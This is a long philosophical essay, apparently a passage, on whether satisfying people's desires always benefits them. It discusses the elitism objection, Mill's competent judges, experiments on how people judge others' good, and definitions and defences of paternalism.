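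It also matters which measure of eudaimonia a researcher uses. The handbook chapter *Eudaimonia in the contemporary science of subjective well-being* describes a wide range of definitions. Carol Ryff and her colleagues treat eudaimonia as functioning fully despite life's challenges, Keyes includes social well-being, and Veronika Huta treats it as a motive to develop the best in oneself. Others identify it partly with flow, or being absorbed in what one is doing. A strong correlation between happiness and one of these is little evidence of a correlation with the others. Martela and Ryan (2023) call the lack of agreement a major obstacle to a cumulative science. They add that the choice of definition affects how governments measure well-being and so which aspects of people's lives policymakers can see. Despite this disagreement, *Eudaimonic and Hedonic Well-Being* (2024) still describes the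 two as prominent varieties of well-being, each with decades of research behind it.

Correlations between questionnaires cannot settle whether the value claim is true. Hooker's amateur sleuth, who wrongly thought she had solved her case, would report that she was satisfied, had a purpose and was using her talents, so she would score highly on both scales. But her answers cannot show whether her failure made her worse off, because she would give the same answers if she had succeeded.

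The correlations also weaken the charge of elitism that Kashdan, Biswas-Diener and King made in the same paper. The stronger the correlation between happiness and eudaimonia, the fewer happy people the supposedly elitist standard leaves out. The paper's two arguments are still consistent, because one could accuse researchers of elitist motives for drawing a distinction that makes little difference.

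Some inequality may remain. In American surveys, people with more education tend to score higher on eudaimonic scales. A critic will say that psychologists wrote the questions to suit people like themselves, while a eudaimonist will say that education helps people develop their potential and so does them good. The figures fit both explanations. To decide between them, we would have to check whether a person could live well and still score low on the questions.

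Some psychologists prefer not to rank desires at all. In *A Tale of two approaches*, Kristjansson attributes to positive psychologists an "antipathy towards moralism, paternalism, and elitism". So when they write about virtue, they say they are only describing what people nearly everywhere value, not recommending it. Kristjansson cites Tiberius's complaint that this dodges the problem. A psychologist who only reports that most people value kindness is not being elitist, but she has not given anyone a reason to think that kindness is good for them. She needs such a reason if she advises a government to promote it.

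### From unwelcome to false

If elitism is to be an objection to a theory, and not just to the manners of its supporters, there must be an argument from the one to the other. Here is one way to set it out:

1. Objective theories imply that some of the things people want do them little or no good.
2. These are mostly things that people with less money or education want.
3. So objective theories imply that privileged people mostly want better things than others do.
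4. It is elitist to imply this.
5. No theory with elitist implications is true.
6. So objective theories are false.

Whether premise 2 is true depends on the list, and the bingo hall and yacht examples suggest that it is false of many lists. Even if it were true of some theory, premises 1 to 4 would show only that the theory has an unwelcome implication. The argument needs premise 5 to conclude that the theory is false, and critics seldom defend that premise.

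Roger Crisp, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that one option is to accept the charge of elitism and point out that a theory "could be both élitist and true". Many unwelcome claims are true. For example, epidemiologists have found that rich people tend to live longer than poor people, and wishing that everyone lived equally long is no reason to doubt the finding.

An objection to Crisp's reply is that well-being is not like length of life. We can count the years people live without relying on anyone's taste, but Crisp himself says that we can decide what belongs on the list only by reflective judgement, or intuition. If philosophers find it obvious that opera is good for people because they grew up with it, their intuition is poor evidence. So there is a good argument from elitism, but it shows only that we have less reason to believe what the philosophers say about opera,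 which might still be true. The argument also has to be made item by item, since hardly anyone needs a privileged upbringing to find it obvious that friendship is good for people. And it applies to critics too, if they find it obvious that all tastes are equal because they live in a consumer society.

The claim that all people matter equally does not support premise 5, because people can matter equally while some are worse off than others. Egalitarians who want to give priority to the worst-off need to identify those people, and would find this harder if they refused on principle to say that one life is going better than another.

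Another way to support premise 5 is to appeal to the resonance constraint, which rules out any theory on which opera benefits the cleaner even though she would never take to it. But then the theory is false because it violates the constraint, not because it is elitist. A theory on which bingo benefits the barrister even though he loathes it would be false for the same reason, and nobody would call that theory elitist.

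Crisp's reply removes an objection to elitist theories but gives no reason to accept one. He also describes a case that might help defenders supply that reason. In it, you are a soul waiting in heaven to be born, and you can have either eighty years of a very fulfilling human life or the life of an oyster, which has only very faint pleasures but can last as long as you like. If all that matters is the amount of pleasure, the oyster's life becomes better once it is long enough. Many people say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lived. They are ranking what the two lives contain, as John Stuart Mill did when he said that some pleasures are higher in quality and appealed to "competent judges" who had tried both kinds.

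However, Crisp notes that some people accept that a long enough oyster life would be better. Even those who reject the oyster's life need not rank opera above bingo, because the cleaner has friends, jokes, hopes and memories, which an oyster lacks. The case gives some reason to think that a ranking of lives can be true, but it doesn't help us much in judging the rankings that people find insulting.

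### Ordinary goods

A less defiant reply is to choose a list of goods that is unlikely to seem snobbish. Badhwar quotes one from Derek Parfit that includes having children, being a good parent, knowledge and the awareness of true beauty. The legal philosopher John Finnis lists play, life and friendship, among other goods. If play is good for people in itself, a cleaner's bingo benefits her for the same reason that a barrister's chess benefits him. Rich and poor people both have friends, children and games, so a list of these goods does not copy the tastes of a privileged class.

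A list can include so many ordinary things that it hardly ranks anything. If every game counts as play, then slot machines probably count too, and perhaps counting grass does if the counter makes a game of it. The list then no longer supports the judgements that led people to prefer it to a desire theory. Hooker avoids this by counting only knowledge of important matters and significant achievements. But people will disagree about what is important or significant, such as whether it is more important to know how stars form or how to calm a frightened child, and critics can say that these requirements bring back the snobbery.

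Even a very ordinary list of what benefits people ranks some things below others, since it leaves out status, revenge and owning more than one's neighbours. If a man gives up his friendships to become the richest person in his street, a supporter of the list can say that he has made a bad exchange. That judgement implies that one of his strongest desires does him no good in itself, but it would be odd to call the judgement elitist.

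### Requiring that people enjoy what is good for them

Crisp also mentions the hybrid theory as a reply. He thinks objective lists seem elitist because they appear to imply that things are good for people who neither want nor enjoy them. On a hybrid theory, the barrister cannot say that sitting through the opera would do the cleaner good, because the cleaner would neither want nor enjoy it.

This answers only half of the charge and may make the other half worse. People who resent being told that opera would be good for them may also resent being told that bingo is not, and hybrid theorists are at least as likely as list theorists to tell them that. As with the man at the slot machines, a list theorist can count the cleaner's enjoyment as a benefit, but a hybrid theorist who sees nothing worthwhile in bingo must say that it does her no good. He can avoid this by counting innocent fun as worthwhile,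 which most people would think sensible, but then his answer to the charge relies on an ordinary list.

The hybrid theory also faces the missing-desires objection, which is that some things seem to benefit people who have no desire for them. Suppose a man is so depressed that he does not care whether he recovers from pneumonia, and when he does recover, he takes no pleasure in it. A hybrid theorist who thinks things benefit people only if they desire or enjoy them must say that the man's recovery has not yet benefited him, although his doctor and family will be sure that it has.

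The hybrid theorist can reply that health is mainly valuable for what it makes possible. If the man's depression lifts in the spring, he will enjoy his walks and his grandchildren, which he could not have done if he had died in January. This is probably much of what his family has in mind. To test whether health also benefits him in itself, we have to suppose that the depression never lifts and he never enjoys anything again. It is then much less obvious that his healthy lungs do him any good. This reply weakens the objection but does not remove it, since some people will still think that he is better off healthy than ill, even if he feels no different.

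To satisfy these people, a hybrid theorist could count what the man would want if he were not depressed. He would certainly want to be healthy, so on this version his recovery benefits him now. But the barrister could likewise say that the cleaner would love the opera if she had grown up with it, so it would be good for her even though she dislikes it. To answer him, the hybrid theorist needs to explain why curing depression reveals what is good for someone and a different upbringing does not. A natural explanation is that the man cared about his health before he fell ill and would be relieved to care about it again, whereas the cleaner has never cared about opera and doesn't feel that anything is missing.

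## Who can judge what is good for another person?

When the barrister says that the cleaner would love opera if she had grown up with it, he claims to know something about her good that she does not. I'll call this the knowledge claim, that someone else can judge better than the person who has a desire whether satisfying it benefits her. The barrister may be right that some desires do people no good and still be a poor judge of which ones, especially when the desires are those of a woman he has hardly spoken to.

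### Mill's competent judges

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known defence of experienced judges in *Utilitarianism*. Critics had called utilitarianism a doctrine worthy only of swine because it held that only pleasure and freedom from pain are desirable for their own sake. Mill replied that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that we can find out which of two pleasures is better by asking people who have experienced both.

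By Mill's test, reading poetry is a more desirable pleasure than lying in the sun if all or almost all of those who have experienced both decidedly prefer poetry, and not because they feel morally obliged to. That might only mean that they get more pleasure from it. Their preference shows that poetry is better in kind only if they prefer it even though they know that it brings more discontent, and would refuse to give it up for any amount of sunbathing that they are capable of enjoying.

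Mill thinks people can judge between two pleasures only if they know both equally well, are equally capable of appreciating and enjoying both, and have the habit of observing themselves. If these judges disagree, the majority's verdict is final. He considers it an "unquestionable fact" that such people prefer a way of life that uses their higher faculties, such as intellect, imagination and moral feeling. He says they would not agree to become fools, even if they were convinced that fools are more satisfied. Mill discounts a fool's disagreement because the fool knows only his own side of the question.

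Mill knew that people who have experienced both higher and lower pleasures often choose the lower. He thinks some give in to temptation, like a drinker who knows his health matters more. Others loved poetry at twenty but no longer read at forty, and Mill believes they lost the ability to enjoy poetry before they gave it up. He calls the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant" and says it soon dies if people's work and company give them no chance to use it.

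Even if the test works, it only ranks pleasures. A lower pleasure is still a pleasure, so on Mill's view it benefits the person who has it. The test could therefore support a barrister who says opera would be better for the cleaner than bingo, but not one who says bingo does her no good.

### Does the test only report the judges' taste?

Critics object that Mill's test selects educated people as judges and so shows only what educated people like. Almost anyone can learn to enjoy bingo in an evening, but learning to enjoy opera may take years. The people who can enjoy both will therefore mostly be opera-goers who have also tried bingo. It would be unsurprising if they preferred opera, since few of them would otherwise have spent years on it. The test excludes people who tried opera and never came to enjoy it, because they cannot enjoy both.

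Mill's account of people who drift away from higher pleasures makes this problem worse. Someone who used to love opera and now prefers bingo would be strong evidence against his ranking of pleasures, but he can reply that she has lost the capacity to enjoy opera. If the only sign of this loss is that she now prefers bingo, then no preference for bingo could ever count against his ranking. A fair test would need some other sign of whether she can still enjoy opera, such as whether she still weeps when she hears *Tosca*. If many people still enjoy opera this much but prefer bingo, then Mill's "unquestionable fact" that people capable of enjoying both kinds of pleasure prefer the higher kind is false.

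Mill requires judges to be equally capable of enjoying both pleasures, which excludes snobs too. A barrister who cannot enjoy bingo is not competent to compare it with opera. Mill also thinks that many people could become competent judges. He says a cultivated mind need not be a philosopher's, and he sees no reason why everyone born in a civilised country should not have enough education to take an intelligent interest in nature, art and history. He blames "wretched education, and wretched social arrangements" for how few people live well.

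Better schools would qualify more people to judge, but they might not make the judgments more reliable. An education that teaches people to enjoy poetry usually also teaches them to think well of those who do. If a judge would be ashamed to prefer bingo to poetry, her preference may reflect her self-image more than the pleasures themselves. Mill excludes preferences that come from a sense of moral obligation, but not those that come from pride. He even says we may attribute the judges' refusal to become fools to pride, though he thinks "a sense of dignity" is the best name for it.

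Even the members of a perfectly fair panel can report only what is better for people like themselves. If nine out of ten tasters prefer pistachio ice cream to vanilla, the tenth is not mistaken that she enjoys vanilla more. Mill lets the majority overrule her. That would be reasonable if one pleasure were better than the other for everyone, but the vote cannot show that. Badhwar praises Mill for recognising how much people differ in their tastes, talents and abilities. Mill's test would be more convincing if it allowed for those differences.

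### Votes and thermometers

Mill can be read as saying that the judges' preference makes a pleasure better, as a vote makes someone mayor. He can also be read as saying that the pleasure is better anyway and their preference only indicates this, as a thermometer indicates the temperature.

Mill's wording gives some support to both readings. He says there is "but one possible answer" to what makes one pleasure more valuable than another, apart from its amount, and his answer is that people who have experienced both prefer it. This suggests that their preference is what makes it more valuable. But he also calls their preference "the test of quality", and compares judging pleasures to deciding which of two pains is more acute. We have to ask people who have felt both a burn and a bruise which hurts more, but their answer doesn't make it hurt more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents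 Mill's view in this second way, saying that some pleasures are more valuable by their very nature and that we can see this from the choices of those who know both.

If the judges' preference is like a vote, they cannot be wrong as a group, so there would be no point in checking them for bias. But it is hard to see why their vote should settle what is good for the cleaner. The theory would resemble a desire theory in which her good depended on the desires of strangers. It would lose what attracts many people to desire theories, respect for what the person herself cares about.

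If the judges' preference is evidence of which pleasure is better, as a thermometer reading is evidence of temperature, we can assess the judges as we would any other witnesses. We can ask how they were chosen, what they might be ashamed to admit and how closely they resemble the person whose good is in question. This interpretation is more believable, but it leaves open what the judges are detecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long-standing objection that duration and intensity already determine how pleasant a pleasure is. So if a higher pleasure is better for some further reason, such as its nobility, Mill has given up the hedonist view that only pleasantness makes pleasures good. He could reply that nobility makes a pleasure more pleasant, though it is not clear how. People who have had two pleasures are well placed to say which they enjoyed more, but it is less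 obvious that they can judge which was nobler.

### "Who is to decide?"

L. W. Sumner asks who is to decide which ways of life are really valuable, and sarcastically lists the enlightened elite, philosopher kings and Mill's competent judges. He thinks that someone must decide if the person's own authentic view of her life does not settle the matter. His question is effective partly because "decide" is ambiguous. Deciding what is good for someone could mean making it good for her, finding out what is good for her, or having the last word on what she does. Objective theorists deny that anyone can make something good for a person by deciding that it is. Having the last word is a matter of authority, which people can have without knowing best, as Clark does over his own pension. The remaining question is who can find out what is good for someone.

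Badhwar answers that if well-being has objective standards, a person who has grasped them can tell which lives meet them. Such a judgement may be sound even when it would be presumptuous to voice it, as she says of the man whose central goals are worthless. "We can apply objective standards to others without announcing them," she writes.

This is a good answer to the complaint that such judgments are rude. It gives us less reason to think they are accurate, since a sister who keeps her opinion to herself may still be wrong. Applying the standards also requires knowing a good deal about the person.

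How much a judge needs to know about someone depends on the theory of well-being. On Badhwar's theory, people have well-being only if they have good values, approve of them and take joy in them. A judge who has identified a man's values as bad can therefore conclude that he lacks well-being without knowing how his life feels to him. To conclude that he is doing well, she would need to know how it feels, and he is usually the best person to ask. Someone who applied this theory lazily would find it easier to condemn other people's lives than to praise them. This is less of a risk with Hooker's list, which includes pleasure. Nobody can work out how much an evening of bingo benefits the cleaner without knowing whether she enjoyed it.

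### What people know best about themselves

People usually know their own tastes, aims and feelings better than anyone else does. Schroeder, Waytz and Epley (2017) point out in *Endorsing Help For Others That You Oppose For Yourself* that we experience our own mental capacities from the inside but have to infer other people's from what they say and do. The same is true of enjoyment. A cleaner who plays bingo knows that she likes the caller's jokes, that she goes mainly to see a friend, and that the evening drags when the friend is away, but a barrister watching her sees only a woman marking numbers on a card.

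Her authority is weaker about the future. Psychologists who study how people predict their own feelings have found that we tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect us. A man who loses his job may expect to be miserable for years but be cheerful again within months. Many desires are for things people don't have yet, so they rest on guesses about what having those things would be like. People can also misremember, as the man at the slot machines does when he forgets by Monday how dull his evenings were. And although the cleaner knows what her aims are, whether achieving them would be good for her in itself is a philosophical question, which she is no better placed to answer than anyone else who thinks about it.

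Even if someone is bad at predicting her own feelings, other people may not be any better at it. Suppose a woman wants to retire to a seaside village where she has spent many happy summers. Her neighbour made the same move and came back after a year. The neighbour knows what the village is like in February, when the café is shut and the bus comes twice a day, but may not know that the woman likes being alone. It would be sensible for the woman to ask her neighbour about February and then work out for herself whether she would mind it.

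Mill was right that experience of an option is valuable evidence about it, but his competent judges may know very little about the person. The knowledge claim is most likely to be true of someone who knows both the option and the person, such as a sister who has lived in the village and has known the woman for sixty years.

Governments seldom have this kind of knowledge about individuals. An official can look up the village's rainfall but not who likes being alone.

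*Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) cites Friedrich Hayek's point that markets, unlike central planners, can use knowledge scattered among many people. This does not refute the claim that some desires do not benefit people, because prices reflect what people want, whether or not it benefits them.

### Judging other people's patience

Real judges may fall well short of Mill's ideal. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), in *What Motivates Paternalism*, studied how people decide what is good for strangers. They gave 303 participants in Cologne, whom they called Choice Architects, the chance to restrict other people's choices between sums of money. This was one of the menus:

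| Option | Today | In six months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most patient | €0 | €15 | €15 |
| Middle | €2 | €12 | €14 |
| Least patient | €4 | €2 | €6 |

The Choice Architects could remove one or two of the three options. They could instead leave an option in place and advise against it, or write the chooser a message, so they did not have to remove an option just to express an opinion. Their pay did not depend on what they removed.

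They removed the option that required the least patience 32.7 per cent of the time, the middle option 11.6 per cent and the one that required the most patience 5.1 per cent. When they removed an option, they said the smaller menu was better for the chooser about 65 per cent of the time, and worse about a quarter of the time.

Ambuehl and colleagues tested two explanations of how the Choice Architects reached these judgements. One was that people who regret their own impatience might want to save others from it, so those who chose impatiently for themselves would restrict others most. The other was that people might hold others to their own ideals, so the patient would restrict others most. They had measured each participant's patience online several days earlier, with the choices arranged differently so that participants could not easily repeat their answers. The results fitted the second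 explanation. Among participants who removed options, the most patient let choosers take about €1 less on the day than the least patient did. The largest possible difference was €5.

The Choice Architects took the choosers' own views into account. They imposed more patience on people who described themselves as impatient and often regretful than on people who said they were impatient and happy about it. But they had motives beyond protecting people from the lure of immediate cash, since they restricted choices at least as much when the economists removed that lure by postponing all the payments by a week.

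They also assumed that other people would choose much as they would. Among those who removed options, the least patient expected choosers to take about €1.30 more on the day than the most patient did. This assumption led to mistakes. In the most patient quarter, 29.5 per cent underestimated how many people their restrictions would affect, compared with 9 per cent in the least patient quarter.

These are clear errors, because the economists could compare the predictions with what people chose. They had no such way to check whether the Choice Architects were wrong about what was good for the choosers. Someone who gives up €15 in six months for €4 today and €2 later may have a bill to pay tonight, or may be making a mistake. A patient person who thinks it is usually a mistake could be right, but if her only reason is that she would not do it herself, she has little evidence about what is good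 for someone else.

About 38 per cent of the Choice Architects never removed an option in the main part of the experiment, but they still had opinions. When Ambuehl and colleagues required everyone to pick a single option for the chooser, patient people tended to pick patient options, and the result hardly changed when they included those who had never removed anything. One of those participants explained, "I will not dictate anyone's choice, even though I have a strong opinion." This participant was willing to judge what was good for a stranger but rejected the interference claim.

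### The same television

Other experiments test whether people think less of a desire because of who has it. In *Inequality in socially permissible consumption*, Hagerty and Barasz (2020) asked Americans what is acceptable for other people to buy. According to the British Psychological Society, participants in the first studies read about a man called Joe, who won a $200 gift card and spent it on a flat-screen television. Some read that he had a well-paid job, and others that he had a low-paid one. The low-paid job put him in the bottom quarter of American household incomes, according to MinnPost's *Why Americans are harsh in judging purchases made by low-income people* (2020).

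Across eleven experiments with about 4,000 adults, participants held poorer people to stricter standards for the same purchases. Hagerty and Barasz found that this was because people presume that those with lower incomes need less. Participants are less likely to have been thinking only about what Joe could afford, since both the richer and the poorer Joe bought the television with a gift card rather than wages, although the poorer one might have had more urgent uses for the $200.

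A participant who called a purchase unacceptable might still have thought it would benefit the buyer, for example that the television would benefit Joe but that he should have spent the money on his children. The belief about needs is closer to a judgement about well-being, and it affected what people were willing to give. Hagerty and Barasz found that participants preferred to give poorer recipients strictly necessary items, even when these were less valuable both objectively and subjectively. People who mean to help the poor may therefore give them less valuable things than they could.

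The double standard also applies to purchases that people usually admire. White (2016), in *Low-income earners deemed less deserving to shop ethically, study finds*, reports on five earlier experiments about expensive "ethical" goods, such as organic food. Participants thought that high earners deserved to buy these goods and that people on low incomes deserved them less. This is another kind of judgement, about what people deserve, but it suggests that a general dislike of televisions is less likely to explain the results about Joe.

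### Other people's self-control

People may also misjudge what is good for others by underestimating them. Schroeder and colleagues ran nine experiments comparing how people choose between help that restricts the recipient's choices, such as food parcels or a ban on large sugary drinks, and help that leaves the choice open, such as cash or calorie counts. They expected people to think restrictive help more effective for those who seem less capable of self-control, planning and rational thought.

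The first experiment used two real charities, the Red Cross, which mostly gives goods, and GiveDirectly, which gives cash. In the second, the psychologists varied how needy and how mentally capable the recipients seemed separately, to distinguish how much help people need from what kind they need. In both experiments, people thought restrictive help was more effective for recipients who seemed less capable. In the third, participants gave more restrictively when the psychologists described the recipients as relatively incompetent.

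This becomes a bias when people overestimate how often others are unable to plan ahead. If someone really cannot plan ahead, a food parcel may help him more than cash. In the next four experiments, participants thought that restrictive policies would work better for other people than for themselves. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to believe they are more mentally capable than others, and say that people effectively treat other adults more like children. A particular person may well have more self-control than those around her, but most people cannot have more than the median.

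The eighth experiment used Thanksgiving, when many Americans eat too much. People rated restrictive policies against obesity as more effective for themselves the day after the holiday than the day before. They may have become more realistic about their own self-control, or just felt full. Either way, the difference between how people see themselves and how they see others can change.

In the last experiment, which reversed the question, participants judged people who received restrictive help to be less mentally capable than those whose help left them free to choose. This could create a vicious circle, in which a ban makes the people it covers look incompetent, which then seems to justify the ban. Schroeder and colleagues mention an 1868 American court case, *Rogers v. Higgins*, which treated "idiots, minors, or married women" as incapable of competent decisions. A husband of the time who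 observed that his wife had no experience of managing money might have been right, because the law gave her so little chance to gain any.

### Doubting a verdict

These experiments give us reason to doubt some verdicts more than others. Suppose someone thinks the television was good for the rich Joe but did the poor one no good, and the only difference she can point to is their incomes. She should distrust at least one of her verdicts, but she can't tell which from the inconsistency alone. She could conclude that the television benefits both men, or that it does neither of them much good.

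The man's sister can check her opinion of his evenings at the slot machines in a similar way. She can ask whether she would say the same about a surgeon who spent his evenings like this, or if she liked slot machines herself. If either answer is no, her opinion probably reflects her own attitudes more than her brother's good. If both answers are yes, and her brother tells her every Sunday how bored he was, the experiments give her little reason to change her mind.

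If people judge one another badly, a critic cannot use that to argue that we should assume everyone benefits from getting what they want, because that assumption is also a judgement about what is good for other people. If we cannot trust our opinions about a stranger's good, we cannot trust the opinion that the television benefits him either.

Trusting only what people say about themselves would not help the critic either. The man who spends four hours at the slot machines may himself say that three of them do him no good, and anyone who accepts his authority about his own life has to agree that his desire to play for those three hours does not benefit him.

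## Is it paternalistic to say that a desire does not benefit someone?

Suppose the man at the slot machines and his sister agree that three of his four hours there do him no good. On Monday evening he wants to play anyway, so she phones the arcade and asks the manager to turn him away. He could agree with everything she believes about his evenings and still be angry that she called. Critics of the value claim fear that it leads to calls like this one. Whether it does depends on what paternalism is and on what else the sister would have to believe to make the call.

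### What counts as paternalism

According to Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person treats another paternalistically if she interferes with his liberty or autonomy, does so without his consent, and does so only because she believes it will promote his good. The sister's phone call meets all three conditions if the manager does what she asks. Her opinion of her brother's evenings does not, because having an opinion does not interfere with his liberty, and telling him about it normally doesn't either.

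Dworkin calls the condition about liberty the trickiest. He imagines a woman who hides her sleeping pills because she fears that her husband will kill himself. She acts for his good and without his consent, but it is unclear whether she limits his liberty. In *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, Fox (2019) describes a similar case. Angus has decided to quit smoking, but tends to give in when he sees his favourite brand, so his brother Malcolm buys up the local shops' whole stock of it first thing every morning. Malcolm violates none of Angus's rights, and may even add to his freedom by helping him carry out his decision. Fox still considers this a clear case of paternalism, because Malcolm treats Angus like a child.

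Cases like this have led some philosophers to define paternalism by the paternalist's reasons instead of by the restriction. On Seana Shiffrin's definition, a person acts paternalistically if she substitutes her judgement or agency for someone else's because she regards hers as in some way better, and the matter concerns his interests or is legitimately his to control. According to Begon, in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, this can include refusing to help someone build shelves because he ought to learn carpentry and would not learn it without a push. On this definition, the paternalist need not mean well. Shiffrin also includes a woman at a conference who interrupts a fumbling questioner and puts his question more clearly. Fox agrees that the woman insults him but finds it odd to call this paternalism, since she may not care about him at all.

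On Jonathan Quong's definition, a paternalist tries to benefit someone in a decision or situation he faces, and does so because of a negative judgement about his ability to handle it well, assuming he has the relevant information. The judgement is about weaknesses in reasoning, willpower or managing emotions, not blameless ignorance. In one of Quong's examples, he refuses to lend someone £50 because he fears that the person will spend it on heroin.

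Here is how the definitions apply to four things the sister might do for her brother's good. The answers for Shiffrin and Quong hold if she distrusts his judgement or willpower and, for Shiffrin, also thinks hers is better.

| What the sister does | Dworkin | Shiffrin | Quong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes that three of the hours do not benefit him | Not paternalistic | Not paternalistic | Not paternalistic |
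| Gives him her reasons, unasked | Not paternalistic | Not paternalistic | Paternalistic |
| Refuses to lend him £50 for the machines | Probably not paternalistic | Paternalistic, on Begon's reading | Paternalistic |
| Has the arcade turn him away | Paternalistic | Paternalistic | Paternalistic |

On all three definitions, the value claim by itself is not paternalistic, because paternalism is a way of treating people, not a belief about them. People can also be paternalistic towards someone while agreeing with them about what is good for them. Malcolm, for example, distrusts only his brother's willpower.

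### When might interference be right?

Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, describes soft paternalism as the view that it can be right to interfere with people for their own good only if they did not choose what they are doing in a substantially voluntary way. John Stuart Mill's example is a man about to cross a damaged bridge. If we cannot warn him because he speaks only Japanese, a soft paternalist would let us hold him back until we find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist thinks we must let him, while a hard paternalist thinks we may sometimes stop him.

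Dworkin separately asks whether we may correct people's aims or only their means. Suppose someone jumps out of a window because he thinks he will float gently to the ground. What Dworkin calls a weak paternalist would restrain him, because he is wrong about the facts. If he jumps because he believes in being spontaneous, only a strong paternalist would restrain him, because his mistake is about what matters. The bride who is wrong about her sweetheart makes the first kind of mistake, and the grass-counter, who knows all about grass, makes the second.

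A soft paternalist has little objection to the man playing the slot machines if he plays voluntarily. But few choices are fully voluntary, and someone has to decide how voluntary a choice must be. Begon warns that people may set this threshold in ways that confirm their existing mistrust of certain groups. The experiments on how people judge one another's self-control make this a serious worry. An official who thinks that poor people buy lottery tickets on impulse and rich people buy shares after careful thought could restrict only the tickets and still call himself a soft paternalist.

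### From "no benefit" to "not allowed"

To get from the value claim to the interference claim, the sister needs an argument like this:

1. Three of her brother's four hours at the machines do not benefit him.
2. She is in a position to know this.
3. He would be better off if the arcade turned him away.
4. If stopping people from doing something would make them better off, that is a reason to stop them.
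5. Nothing defeats that reason in this case, including any right he has to decide how to spend his evenings.
6. So she may have the arcade turn him away.

The value claim is only the first premise. It does not even show that he would be better off kept out, since hours that do him no good may also do him no harm. If he would otherwise sit at home watching programmes that bore him, he gains nothing from the ban and loses the one hour he enjoys. He may also feel humiliated when he is turned away at the door.

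A theory of well-being also does not imply that anyone should promote other people's good. Roger Crisp makes this point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and Badhwar adds that only a theory of ethics can imply this, and that a sensible one will include a warning against being a busybody. This is correct, but it may not reassure the critic, because most people already believe that they have some reason to help others. Once they accept that a ban would make the man better off, they have some reason to support it.

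The argument therefore depends mainly on whether anything defeats that reason. Followers of Kant think something always does, because overruling a competent adult treats him as a mere means to his own good. Begon discusses a related idea, that a person's autonomy gives others an exclusionary reason. This is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. For example, a judge may be convinced by an illegally obtained confession and still have to set it aside. Similarly, the sister may be right to distrust her brother's willpower and still have to ignore that distrust when deciding what to do. If she accepts this, she can believe the first four premises and still leave the phone alone.

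Rejecting the value claim would not prevent paternalism either. According to *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026), the philosopher Sarah Conly holds that people's welfare consists in satisfying as many of their desires as possible. She also defends coercing people for their own good, provided the coercion helps them get what they themselves want. Suppose the man most wants to learn Italian but never does because he is always at the arcade. On her view, we could justify keeping him out without claiming that slot machines are worthless.

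Still, accepting the value claim makes some interference easier to defend, even though it does not justify any. On a theory that counts every desire, frustrating the man's desire to play is always a loss to him, so a paternalist has to show that he gains more than he loses. Someone who denies that the desire counts can ignore that loss. She also has reasons to correct people's aims, whereas Conly's argument supports correcting only their means.

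### Forcing good things on people

A further reply is that forcing good things on people often fails to benefit them. Badhwar argues that imposing values on people is self-defeating, because the values benefit them only if they find them attractive enough to make them their own. Someone who pursues good values "kicking and screaming" gains nothing. On her theory, the central values are thinking for oneself and seeking the truth, which nobody can impose. Others can only set an example, persuade, and provide conditions in which people are likely to develop these traits.

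The philosopher Will Kymlicka makes a similar claim about whole lives. He thinks that people's lives go better only if they lead them from the inside, according to their own beliefs about value. Ronald Dworkin (not the Dworkin who defined paternalism) gives the example of a misanthrope whom other people love. If he considers their love worthless, it does not make his life better for him. On this view, nothing benefits a person unless they endorse it. Thomas Hurka objects that endorsement may increase a good's value without being necessary for it. A friendship the misanthrope did not endorse would then benefit him less than one he did, but it would still benefit him.

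The reply works better against making people do things than against stopping them. If the sister drags her brother to the opera, he will probably sit there resenting her. But the manager who turns the man away does not require him to value anything. The man may go to a café instead, meet an old friend and enjoy himself, which is a benefit he endorses but would not have had without the ban. Badhwar's own theory allows for this. She thinks that bad values rule out well-being, so weakening someone's bad values might help him, even if nobody can force him to adopt better ones.

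People can also come to endorse what others once forced on them. Many adults are glad that their parents made them practise the piano, but others who had to practise have hated it ever since. A prediction that a particular person will later be glad can therefore be wrong.

### Arneson's change of mind

Richard Arneson's career shows how a philosopher can move from the value claim to hard paternalism. According to Begon, he argued in 1980 that we must never interfere with an adult's choices that concern only that adult. He held an informed-desire theory of welfare in 1989 but had given it up by the late 1990s. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* traces the change to three problems. People can have false beliefs about their own good, and they want many things that have nothing to do with it. Severe injustice can also damage desires so badly that even calm and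 informed reflection would not repair them.

Arneson then adopted an objective list and denied that people must endorse something for it to benefit them. He imagines Samantha, who has written an excellent poem but thinks it adds nothing to her life, because she has accepted a silly theory of art without reflecting on it. Arneson thinks the poem makes her life better anyway, though she would be even better off if she appreciated it. In a second version, Samantha also loves someone who loves her back, but she has become a Stoic who believes attachment spoils a life, so she neither endorses the relationship nor wants it. She gets plenty of contentment from other things. Arneson finds it implausible that the love has no value for her merely because of her philosophy.

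The example of the poem is more convincing, because a bad theory of art is a poor reason for thinking that an achievement is worthless. The example of love is less convincing, because it is hard to imagine loving someone without in any way wanting to be with them. If Samantha's face lights up when her partner comes in, she has some positive attitude towards the relationship, whatever she says about it. A positive feeling of this kind is enough to satisfy Fanciullo's version of the resonance constraint.

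If people can be wrong about their own good in this way, their refusal of help does not show that the help would be useless. But Arneson does not think this is enough to justify interference, and he gives further arguments for hard paternalism. One concerns Tom, a young man who is upset about something trivial, such as losing a job competition, and decides to kill himself to express his displeasure. He is not mentally ill, and he knows that he will get over it if he lives. The philosopher Joel Feinberg holds that nobody may stop a voluntary choice that concerns only the person who makes it. This implies that we must let Tom go ahead, which Arneson finds unacceptable. He says that being alive is normally a precious opportunity, which people have a duty not to throw away. A terminally ill patient in great pain is different, because illness has destroyed most of that opportunity's value.

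Tom's case is a strong objection to Feinberg, but it has little to do with the value claim. Even a theory that counts every desire implies that dying would be bad for Tom, as it does for the angry adolescent. Arneson and Feinberg can agree about what is good for Tom and still disagree about whether he has a right to do something very bad for him.

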